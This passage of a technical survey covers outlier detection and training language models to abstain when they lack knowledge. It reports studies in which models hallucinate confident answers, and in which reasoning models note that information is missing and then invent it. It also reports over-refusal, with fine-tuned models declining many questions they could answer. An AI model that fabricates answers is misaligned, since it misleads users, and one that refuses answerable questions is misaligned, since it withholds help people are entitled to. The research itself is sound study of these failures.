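It is also doubtful whether one of the paper's benchmarks measures how well a classifier detects unfamiliar inputs. The familiar data are film reviews, and the unfamiliar data are the same kind of review after people edited them to reverse the sentiment. A positive review that has been made negative still belongs to a known class, so the classifier should label it negative.

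### Asking a language model for missing classes

The method of Xu and colleagues, CoNAL, tries to produce fluent examples of classes that the classifier lacks. It works in four steps:

1. Give GPT-3 the names of the known classes and ask it to continue the list.
2. Remove names that a thesaurus gives as synonyms of known classes, such as "happiness" if "joy" is known.
3. Show a smaller language model, GPT-J, one example from each known class, and ask for a new example in the same format with one of the new names.
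4. Train the classifier on about 100,000 of these examples as outliers.

To keep the test fair, Xu and colleagues also removed the names of the held-out classes from their list. But when "sadness" was held out, the list still included "despair" and "disappointment", so the training outliers could closely resemble the held-out class.

Generated text is noisy. In a sample from a news dataset, 41% of the examples belonged to new classes and about half belonged to known ones. This is the problem of familiar data in the outlier set, at a far higher rate than in most collected sets. CoNAL therefore replaces the uniform target with a gentler loss. If $c(x)$ is the network's highest class probability on $x$, the outlier loss is

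$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; c(x_{\text{out}}) - c(x_{\text{in}}))\big]$$

over pairs of one outlier and one familiar example. If the network gives the familiar example 0.9 and the outlier 0.7, the loss is zero. The uniform target would keep pushing the 0.7 down, even if the supposed outlier were really an example of a known class.

These are AUROC figures for BERT, averaged over different choices of held-out classes where a dataset has more than one:

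| Training | Questions (TREC-10) | News (AGNews) | Emotions in tweets | Relations (TACRED) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 76.6% | 76.4% | 85.0% | 46.3% | 71.1% |
| Standard OE, Wikipedia text | 85.0% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 46.2% | 74.6% |
| Standard OE, generated text | 74.2% | 85.5% | 91.0% | 53.5% | 76.0% |
| CoNAL | 90.8% | 82.6% | 93.4% | 50.9% | 79.4% |

The advantage of CoNAL's gentler loss comes from one dataset, TREC-10. On the other three, standard OE with the same generated text scores about a point higher than CoNAL on average. But on TREC-10, standard OE also lowered classification accuracy from 96.6% to 71.3%. The 100,000 noisy outliers overwhelmed the dataset's roughly 2,800 training examples, and only 40% of the class names that GPT-3 proposed for it were actually new. On the other datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points. CoNAL's loss is therefore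 safer for a small training set, but may be unnecessary for a large one.

The remaining errors seem to come mostly from the generated sentences rather than from wrong guesses at the missing class names. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-J the true name of the held-out class, the average AUROC rose only from 79.4% to 80.6%. Training with the same loss on real examples of that class raised it to 88.0%. Stronger language models may generate better sentences. The experiments also measured whether the classifier abstains on its own mistakes, as in selective question answering.

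### Pooling words by attention

Summarization and translation systems have no classes, but their networks compute a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). A simple detector averages these vectors and measures how far the average is from those of familiar texts. *AP-OOD* points out that averaging can hide what makes a text unusual. For example, if familiar texts have two tokens with vectors $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and unfamiliar texts have two with vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, both average to $(0,0)$ and the detector can't tell them apart.

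AP-OOD instead learns a number of directions $w_j$, and gives more weight to tokens that point along them. For a text with token vectors $z_1, \dots, z_S$, it computes

$$a_j = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j \cdot z_s}}{\sum_{t=1}^{S} e^{\beta\, w_j \cdot z_t}}\; w_j \cdot z_s, \qquad d^2 = \sum_j (a_j - \bar{a}_j)^2$$

where $\bar{a}_j$ is the same quantity for all the familiar training texts joined together. In the example, take $w = (1,1)$ and $\beta = 1$. The familiar tokens have products of 2 and $-2$ with $w$, and the first gets 98% of the weight, so $a$ is about 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens have a product of zero, so $a$ is zero and $d^2$ is about 3.7. With $\beta = 0$, every token has equal weight and the method is back to averaging.

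Without outliers, training makes $d^2$ small for familiar texts, and an extra term keeps the directions from shrinking to zero. With outliers, training uses the loss of the hypersphere classifier from one-class detection. The same detector can therefore be trained with no outliers, a handful or many thousands. The language model stays frozen, so detection does not reduce its accuracy.

The main experiment used a model that summarizes BBC news articles, with general web text as outliers. Detection improved steadily as the number of outliers grew from zero to 10,000, and AP-OOD had a higher AUROC than the other methods at every number tested. Nearly all the methods detected Reddit posts and chat dialogues almost perfectly with as few as eight outliers. News from other publishers was harder to detect, and a large set of outliers helped more there.

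The table shows FPR95, the share of unfamiliar texts accepted, for detectors that use the input's token vectors. The translation system turns English into French, and its detector used 100,000 outliers from a web collection.

| Task | Unfamiliar text | No outliers in training | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| Summarization | Articles from 38 publishers | 5.8% | 0.4% |
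| Translation | Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Translation | Subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| Translation | Law | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Translation | Medicine | 61.6% | 79.8% |

(Even the version without training outliers used some to choose its settings.)

The average over all eight translation tests improved from 75.3% to 49.4%, but legal and medical texts became harder to detect. A detector trained to reject web text may treat formal documents as familiar because they differ so much from it. The paper acknowledges that the choice of outliers affects the boundary and that good results on a few test sets may not carry over to others.

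It also explains why large language models are a difficult next step. Their training data are often secret, and so broad that it is hard to find text that is clearly unfamiliar. In a small trial with Pythia-160M, a language model trained on a wide mixture of text, AP-OOD without training outliers accepted 55.8% of the unfamiliar texts on average, compared with 59.3% when texts were judged by how badly the model predicted them.

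## From an outlier score to a decision to abstain

A detector produces a score, but a deployed system has to either answer or abstain, and unfamiliarity is only one reason to abstain. A dog-breed classifier should decline to label a toaster, an unfamiliar object that belongs to none of its classes. It may also be right to abstain on a blurry photo that could show a husky or a malamute, because the photo is hard to label even though the classifier has learned both breeds.

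Research on selective classification deals mainly with familiar inputs that are hard to classify. Coverage is the share of inputs a selective classifier answers, and risk is its error rate on those answers. If it answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its risk is 5%. Abstaining more often lowers coverage and usually lowers risk too.

### Counting every kind of failure

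The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier labels four inputs, and only its third most confident answer is wrong. As it goes from answering one input to all four, its risk is 0%, 0%, 33% and 25%, which averages 15%. If the wrong answer had been its least confident, the average would be 6%.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that researchers should use this measure for any method meant to catch a classifier's failures. The usual tests of outlier detection only measure how well a detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so they reward it for accepting a familiar image that the classifier mislabels. Researchers can also tell whether the classifier labeled an image correctly, while it is often unclear how much blur or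 change of style makes an image unfamiliar.

AUROC can also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it can favor a less accurate classifier. Classifiers trained with different methods make different mistakes, and a method that lowers accuracy may add mistakes that are easy to detect, which raises the AUROC. The area under the risk-coverage curve penalizes those extra mistakes.

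Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes, using data that included tissue slides and wildlife camera pictures. The plain MSP did best overall.

### The best rule for unfamiliar and hard inputs

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, work out when a system should abstain if it receives both unfamiliar and hard inputs. They use three costs:

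- $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of rejecting a familiar input.
- $c_{\text{out}}$ is the cost of answering an outlier.
- $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ is the cost of answering a familiar input wrongly.

The total to minimize is

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{wrong answer}) + c_{\text{in}}\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{reject}) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{answer})$$

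One can minimize this separately for each input $x$. Let $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ be its densities, meaning how common it is among familiar inputs and among outliers. Rejecting $x$ adds $c_{\text{in}}P_{\text{in}}(x)$ to the total. Answering adds the cost of a possible wrong label plus $c_{\text{out}}P_{\text{out}}(x)$. Dividing both by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule, which is to reject when

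$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\big(1 - \max_c p(c|x,i)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} \;>\; c_{\text{in}}$$

Here $p(c|x,i)$ is again the probability of class $c$ if the input is familiar. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.3$, the rule treats three inputs as follows:

| | Top class probability, if familiar | Outlier density / familiar density | Left side of the rule | Decision |
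|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.98 | 1 | 0.31 | reject |
| Input B | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.18 | answer |
| Input C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | reject |

A confidence threshold of 0.8 would do the reverse, answering A and rejecting B. A pure outlier detector that rejects when the density ratio exceeds 0.5 would get A and B right, but it would also answer C, which is certainly familiar, even though C has an even chance of getting the wrong label.

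Both simpler detectors are special cases of the rule. If $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, only the class probability matters, and the system should reject an input when the chance of a mistake exceeds $c_{\text{in}}/(1 - c_{\text{in}})$, or 25% in this example. If $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, mistakes on familiar inputs carry no penalty and only the density ratio matters.

Confidence alone can fail badly because a classifier divides its probability among the known classes. Suppose that 90% of the inputs with a certain appearance belong to a missing class, 9% are cats and 1% are dogs. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs should give "cat" a probability of 90% for these inputs, but that answer would be right only 9% of the time. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that any fixed confidence threshold disagrees with the optimal decision on some data. Outlier exposure reduces the problem if the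 training outliers include such inputs, because training then lowers the classifier's confidence on them.

In one common case, a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not the input is familiar, and the operator limits the total share of abstentions. The best score under the rule is then $s_2$, the probability that the input is familiar and the top class is correct. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the same score from the training losses.

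### Estimating the two quantities

The true densities are unknown, so Narasimhan and colleagues replace them with estimates. Their first method needs only familiar data. It puts the MSP and an existing outlier score into the rule, using the outlier score in place of the ratio of familiar to outlier density. They tried two outlier scores, the size of the feature vector and a residual score, which measures how much of the vector lies outside the directions that familiar features usually take.

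The second method trains on labeled familiar data and a wild mixture. The classifier has an extra output that learns to tell the two apart, which yields an estimate of $P_{\text{wild}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$. If $\pi$ is the share of outliers in the mixture, then

$$\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\frac{P_{\text{wild}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} - (1-\pi)\Big]$$

On inputs that are certainly familiar, the outlier density is zero, so $P_{\text{wild}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$ equals $1-\pi$. The method therefore estimates $\pi$ by averaging the extra output's estimate of this ratio over a small set of such inputs. For example, if the average is 0.9, then $\pi = 0.1$, and for an input with an estimate of 1.2, the outlier density is $(1.2 - 0.9)/0.1 = 3$ times the familiar density. Dividing by $\pi$ also magnifies errors, so an estimate of 1.25 instead of 1.2 would give 3.5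 instead of 3.

The table shows results on CIFAR-100 when half of the test inputs are outliers. The scores are areas under the risk-coverage curve, where accepting an outlier counts three times as much toward the risk as mislabeling a familiar image. The outliers in the wild mixture were general web pictures.

| Method | House numbers | Places365 | LSUN scenes | LSUN scenes, resized | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
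| MSP, no outliers | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.325 | 0.392 | 0.350 |
| Standard OE | 0.312 | 0.305 | 0.260 | 0.204 | 0.259 |
| Combined rule, feature size, no outliers | 0.223 | 0.286 | 0.226 | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Combined rule, residual score, no outliers | 0.204 | 0.308 | 0.234 | 0.296 | 0.461 |
| Combined rule, trained on wild data | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.243 | 0.187 | 0.249 |

The version trained on wild data is slightly better than standard OE in four columns and equal in the fifth. More surprisingly, the version with feature size beats standard OE in four columns without using any outliers. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of outlier gives poor density estimates for another kind. When the wild outliers came from the test's own dataset, the version trained on them was the best method on five of seven test sets.

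The rule's performance depends on how accurate its estimates are. On ImageNet, the version that used feature size did worse than plain MSP on all eight test sets. The version that used the residual score did better than MSP on five and worse on three.

Plain MSP also did worst in four of the five columns above, although Jaeger and colleagues found it the best score overall. The two results are compatible because half the inputs here were outliers and accepting one carried a heavy penalty, whereas Jaeger and colleagues tested many other kinds of failure, including mistakes on altered images of known classes.

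### When outlier exposure hides ordinary mistakes

Outlier exposure can make it harder to detect mistakes on familiar inputs. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers with and without outliers and tested, on familiar images only, whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, standard OE lowered the AUROC from 88.5% to 86.4% and raised the average risk over all levels of coverage from 4.7% to 5.8%.

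The damage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the average risk for the same kind of network stayed at about 0.48%. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, the network accepted 39% of its mistakes, up from 30%.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowers confidence on correct answers too, and that it packs the features of each class more tightly relative to the distance between classes. Tight clusters help separate familiar images from outliers. But the features of a cat image misclassified as a dog then lie deep in the dog cluster, where the network is as confident as it is about real dogs. The measurements fit this explanation, but they don't show that the tighter clusters cause the problem.

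Their method, OpenMix, combines two ideas from earlier work. It blends each outlier with a familiar image, as MixOE does, but assigns the outlier's share of the target to a reject class instead of spreading it over all the known classes:

$$\tilde{y} = m\,y_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,y_{\text{reject}}$$

Here $m$ is the familiar image's share of the blend. With $m = 0.7$, a blend of a cat and a mountain has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for the reject class. At test time, OpenMix ignores the reject class and uses the highest probability among the known classes. The blends are meant to resemble hard familiar images more closely than ordinary outliers do.

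The table compares versions of the method on a ResNet-110. RegMixup blends familiar images with one another and uses no outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10, AUROC for mistakes | CIFAR-10, average risk | CIFAR-100, AUROC for mistakes | CIFAR-100, average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.95% | 84.9% | 8.9% |
| Standard OE | 90.0% | 1.01% | 83.8% | 10.3% |
| Reject class, no blending | 91.2% | 0.96% | 85.5% | 9.4% |
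| Blending, uniform target | 87.1% | 1.24% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| RegMixup | 89.4% | 0.79% | 84.8% | 7.6% |
| OpenMix | 92.1% | 0.63% | 85.8% | 7.4% |

Combining the reject class with blending lowers the average risk, but neither does so alone. On CIFAR-100, much of the improvement comes from making fewer mistakes rather than detecting them better. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.8%, while the AUROC rose by less than a point. RegMixup has nearly the same average risk on CIFAR-100, so the outliers seem to add little there, although they matter more on CIFAR-10.

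OpenMix also improved the detection of mistakes on heavily corrupted test images, raising the average AUROC from 73.3% to 80.4% across 15 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10. Classifiers lose accuracy under this kind of covariate shift, and better detection lets a system reject the images it has probably mislabeled instead of all the corrupted ones.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues present OpenMix as a single method for detecting both mistakes and outliers, but it loses most of outlier exposure's improvement in detecting outliers. With CIFAR-10 and the same ResNet, the average FPR95 on six sets of unfamiliar images was 51.7% for ordinary training, 39.7% for OpenMix and 5.3% for standard OE. A system that must detect both may do better if it estimates separately whether an input is familiar and which class it belongs to, as in the combined rule.

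### Better calibration on mixed data

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Hendrycks and colleagues tested calibration on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, and counted every answer on an unfamiliar image as wrong. Before the test, they adjusted each network's softmax temperature using held-out familiar images. The calibration error below is the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy.

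| Familiar data | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% |

This is consistent with the OpenMix results. Half of the test images had no correct answer, so lowering the network's confidence on them brings its overall confidence closer to its accuracy, even if its confidence on familiar images becomes less informative. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence can be used to identify mistakes. A classifier that gives every familiar image 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated on those images, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

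With ten classes, the MSP can't fall below 10%, although the chance of a correct answer on an outlier is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rescaled confidence so that 10% becomes zero and 100% stays the same. With outlier exposure, this lowered the calibration error for CIFAR-10 from 9.3% to 6.7%. It made almost no difference for CIFAR-100, where the lowest possible MSP is only 1%.

### Learning when answers will be wrong

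Some unfamiliar inputs have correct answers. A system trained to answer questions about encyclopedia articles may also answer many questions about news stories correctly, so it shouldn't abstain on every question about news.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, therefore trained a separate model, a calibrator, to predict whether the system's answer would be wrong. They trained the calibrator partly on the system's behavior on questions from an unfamiliar domain, which could differ from the test domain. They trained the system itself on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets.

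At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of the questions with the calibrator and 48% with its own probabilities. As with outlier exposure, training on one kind of unfamiliar data helped with other kinds. But the calibrator learned to predict errors rather than unfamiliarity, which requires knowing the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions, while standard OE needs no labels for its outliers.

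### Setting a threshold without the test novelty

An operator can set a threshold using familiar data alone. For example, with 1,000 held-out familiar images, the operator can choose the threshold that rejects the 50 least familiar. The system will then reject about 5% of familiar inputs in deployment, as long as they still resemble the held-out images. This controls false alarms but doesn't measure how many outliers the system will catch.

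Another option is to limit the total share of inputs on which the system abstains. If staff can review 10% of all inputs, the system can send them the 10% that score as most outlier-like. Finding this threshold requires only unlabeled deployment data. However, if 20% of the inputs are outliers, even a perfect detector has to accept half of them.

Narasimhan and colleagues handle such a limit by estimating the class probabilities and density ratio once, then trying many values of the costs. Among the resulting detectors that stay within the limit, they keep the one with the lowest estimated total cost. This avoids retraining the network but requires an estimate of the share of outliers in deployment.

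One could also choose the threshold using artificial outliers, such as the distorted versions of familiar images that Hendrycks and colleagues used to choose the weight on their outlier loss. But a threshold that catches 95% of these distorted images may catch far fewer real outliers, as the three-dataset tests by Shafaei and colleagues suggest.

### When outliers become rarer or more common

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common outliers are, but the results of using a detector do. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 20% of outliers:

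| | Half of inputs are outliers | 5% of inputs are outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted inputs that are outliers | 17% | 1% |
| Share of rejected inputs that are familiar | 6% | 54% |

When outliers are rare, most of this detector's rejections are false alarms, even with the same network and threshold. In Narasimhan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, the weighted risk of standard OE averaged 0.15 over the five test sets when a quarter of the inputs were outliers, and 0.45 when three quarters were.

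The best decision for a given input can change too. Suppose the costs in the earlier example were set for equal numbers of familiar inputs and outliers. If outliers fall to 5% of inputs, there are 19 familiar inputs for each outlier, so the density term in the rule should be divided by 19. The left side for input A then falls from 0.31 to about 0.03, so the system should now answer it.

Calibration shifts in the same way. Suppose that, in an even mixture of outliers and familiar images, half of the inputs that get 50% confidence are outliers and the rest are familiar images that the network labels correctly. If outliers fall to 5% of all inputs, about 95% of the answers in this group will be correct, but the network will still give them 50% confidence.

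## Training language models to say they do not know

Kamath and colleagues trained a separate calibrator to decide when a question-answering system should abstain. A language model can also abstain by writing "I don't know". Without training to do so, it often gives a fluent but false answer instead, which researchers call a hallucination.

Teaching a model to abstain resembles outlier exposure. The questions it can't answer correspond to the outliers, and the reply "I don't know" corresponds to the uniform target or the reject class. Over-refusal, or declining a question the model could have answered, corresponds to a false alarm.

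Only part of this analogy comes from the researchers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compares its results with earlier findings, including those of Hendrycks and Gimpel, that the outputs of ordinary networks approach a predictable default as inputs become less familiar. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) cites work on detecting outliers with unlabeled data, but describes that work's problem and approach as different from its own. The comparison with uniform targets, reject classes and false alarms is an interpretation that goes beyond both papers.

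### Falling back on a blind guess

Language models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining on a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning on a smaller set of questions and answers then teaches them how to respond. Some fine-tuning questions concern facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Kang and colleagues argue that the model struggles to learn the right answer to each of these, but can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer they usually have. The best single response distribution for all of them is a blind guess:

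$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$. With cross-entropy, the blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. If half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the answer B and half have C, giving B and C 50% each results in an average loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for giving all four options 25%. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model makes the same guess when it is later given other unfamiliar questions.

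They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, using multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave its correct answer less than about 70% probability. They trained one model on a set where the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D, and a second on a set where those answers were all B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached equal probabilities for all four options, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C. The first model therefore learned the output that standard OE trains for, without an explicit uniform target.

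A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned three models on different labels:

1. The correct answer to every question.
2. "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, and the correct answer for the others.
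3. The same share of "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity.

On less familiar questions, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second said "I don't know" more often. The third model, a control, behaved the same regardless of how familiar the question was. This rules out the explanation that a model abstains just because it has often seen "I don't know" in training, and shows that those labels have to be on questions the model can't answer.

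The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for each. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one, and either −3 or 0 for abstaining. A random guess among four options receives −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the model that received −3 for abstaining learned to guess, and the model that received 0 learned to abstain. When abstaining receives 0, answering has a higher average reward only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

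Longer texts are harder to relabel, because a biography can mix facts the model has learned with facts it hasn't. For these texts, Kang and colleagues used a reward model, a network that predicts how factual a text is. A reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar claims. If its training texts come from a more knowledgeable model, they include true claims that the reward model can't verify, and it learns to reward unfamiliar claims in general. Kang and colleagues therefore took the training texts from the same pretrained model that the reward model was built on. That model's texts on unfamiliar subjects contain mostly false claims, so the reward model learned to give such claims low scores. The share of true facts in generated biographies was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with the usual reward model and 64% with the one trained on these texts. For plots of films and books, the figures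 were 45%, 54% and 80%.

In all these experiments, the test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so the results don't show whether abstention carries over to other kinds of question.

### Testing the model to find its outliers

People can't tell which questions a model will get wrong just by reading them, so refusal training starts by testing the model. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asks the pretrained model each training question once and compares its answer with the correct one. It then fine-tunes the model on the correct answers, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The model gives an answer either way, so its confidence is separate from the answer, much like the extra output in the shared discriminator that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested.

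A variant sorts the questions without using the correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the least consistent answers are marked as unsure. In 8 of 12 comparisons, this variant was better than the original version at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, train a model to refuse outright when it does not know the answer. They ask it each TriviaQA question ten times and count the question as known only if all ten answers are correct. They then train the model to respond to known questions with one of its own correct answers and to all others with a fixed refusal.

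The table shows results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, for which 45% of the test questions counted as known by this standard. The last row is calculated for comparison. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The worse response to a known question is a refusal.

| Method | Correct answers | Justified refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to admit ignorance, no training | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
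| Fine-tuning on refusals | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |
| Refusing every question | 0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model refuse 84% of the unknown questions, but also 43% of the known ones, which would be a very high false alarm rate in an image detector. After DPO, the model answered many of the known questions it had been refusing, but it refused only 70% of the unknown ones. Much of DPO's effect was to make the model more willing to answer, although the higher total suggests that the model also got somewhat better at distinguishing known from unknown questions.

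### A reject class in the vocabulary

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a fixed vocabulary, so it is a classifier with thousands of classes. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add one more token, which stands for "I don't know" and works like a reject class. They don't collect any outliers. Instead, they continue pretraining on ordinary text and use the model's own mistakes. Whenever its most probable token is wrong, a share $\lambda$ of the training target moves from the correct token to the new one:

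$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{top}}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability of the correct token, $p_{\text{top}}$ is the highest probability of any token, and $\Pi$ is set to 0.5. Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "Germany" 0.6 and "France" 0.3. Then $\lambda$ is 0.25, so the target is 75% "France" and 25% "I don't know".

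If the model's top token is correct, $\lambda$ is zero, and an extra loss discourages false alarms by penalizing any probability on the new token. Without this penalty and the limit set by $\Pi$, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on "I don't know" everywhere.

Cohen and colleagues call $\lambda$ an uncertainty factor, but it measures error more than uncertainty. If the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.20 and "France" 0.19, it has low confidence in both, yet $\lambda$ is only 0.025. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.01, the model is confidently wrong and $\lambda$ is 0.49. In this respect the method resembles Kamath and colleagues' calibrator more than outlier exposure.

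The table shows results for Mistral 7B, a model from 2023. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. PopQA is a set of questions built from simple facts.

| Method | TriviaQA, precision | TriviaQA, recall | PopQA, precision | PopQA, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
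| Threshold on the original model's confidence | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| "I don't know" token | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA, the new token removed many wrong answers without reducing the number of correct ones. On PopQA, it removed about four in ten of the correct answers. Training on the same text with the ordinary loss changed little, so the gains didn't come from training on more text.

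The method also treats every wrong prediction as a sign of missing knowledge, although many sentences can continue with any of several reasonable words. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to tokens that carry facts, such as names.

### Learning from unlabeled answers

HaloScope tries to detect false answers after the model has written them. Du and colleagues describe a deployed model's answers as a mixture, like wild data, in which true answers are the familiar part and false ones are the outliers.

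HaloScope follows the same outline as SAL, an earlier method, but uses the model's internal features instead of gradients. It takes the feature vector at the last token of each answer, subtracts the average, and scores the answer by how far the vector extends along the few directions in which the vectors vary most. A small classifier then learns to separate the high-scoring answers from the rest. This relies on false answers lying farther from the center than true ones. Unlike SAL, HaloScope has no set of labeled familiar examples, only 100 held-out questions for choosing its settings.

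For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 78.6% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The best alternative without labels reached 68.0%, and a classifier trained with a true-or-false label for every answer reached 81.0%. HaloScope also had a large lead on one of the other three datasets, but it led by less than two points on the remaining two.

When Du and colleagues applied the directions from TriviaQA to TruthfulQA, the AUROC was still 76.3%. However, they trained the final classifier on TruthfulQA answers, so this tests only whether the directions transfer. They leave open how to train a classifier that still works when future answers differ from the unlabeled ones. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which includes HaloScope as a chapter, lists the same problem as future work.

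### New topics, false premises and missing information

Like outlier exposure, refusal training has to carry over to new kinds of input. Cheng and colleagues tested their TriviaQA-trained models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Correct answers and justified refusals made up 69.9% of responses after fine-tuning and 66.5% after DPO, compared with 61.5% for the instruction alone. These gains are not clear evidence of transfer, because the model knew only about a quarter of the questions and refusing all of them would have scored 75.4%.

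Zhang and colleagues held out half of the subject areas in two datasets. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and computed the average precision, which is high when correct answers come first. For LLaMA 13B, R-Tuning scored 77.3% on the held-out subjects in one dataset and 77.4% in the other, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 64.1% and 67.4%. With two smaller models, the methods differed by at most 3.5 points, and R-Tuning scored higher in some cases and lower in others.

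Models trained with R-Tuning also refused 87% to 99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, many of which have false premises or ask about made-up concepts. Ordinary fine-tuned models refused at most 35%. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned model refused 98% of questions about invented entities. But these sets contain no answerable questions, so a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

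Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combine 20 datasets that include both questions a model should answer and questions it shouldn't. They distinguish six reasons to abstain:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question has a false premise.
- The model's information may be out of date.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail.
- It is unclear what the user wants.

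For example, a model can't say how much medicine to give a dog if the owner states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight, and more medical knowledge wouldn't help. To test such cases, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary math and science problems and deleted the information needed to solve them.

The models abstained on nearly all the questions in one set with no known answers, but on almost none of the unanswerable questions in a medical dataset. Larger Llama models were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They sometimes wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then made it up and gave a definite answer. The tests covered models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. They are also approximate, because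 the responses were classified by an automatic judge that agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate when a problem is unsolvable, but the models still fail to abstain. For such problems, the network may already contain the signal it needs, and training has to make the model abstain in response to it.

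More recent evidence suggests that models still struggle when information is missing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of the models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Expressions of doubt separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 56%. When a question left out what it referred to and the models answered anyway, 52% of the answers were wrong. Only 27 of 471 such answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption.

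### Rewarding abstention over error

Several recent methods use reinforcement learning to teach models to abstain. A two-level reward gives abstaining the same score as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. *TruthRL* (2025) finds that training with this reward quickly drives abstention to nearly zero, while a three-level reward that scores abstaining above a wrong answer preserves it.

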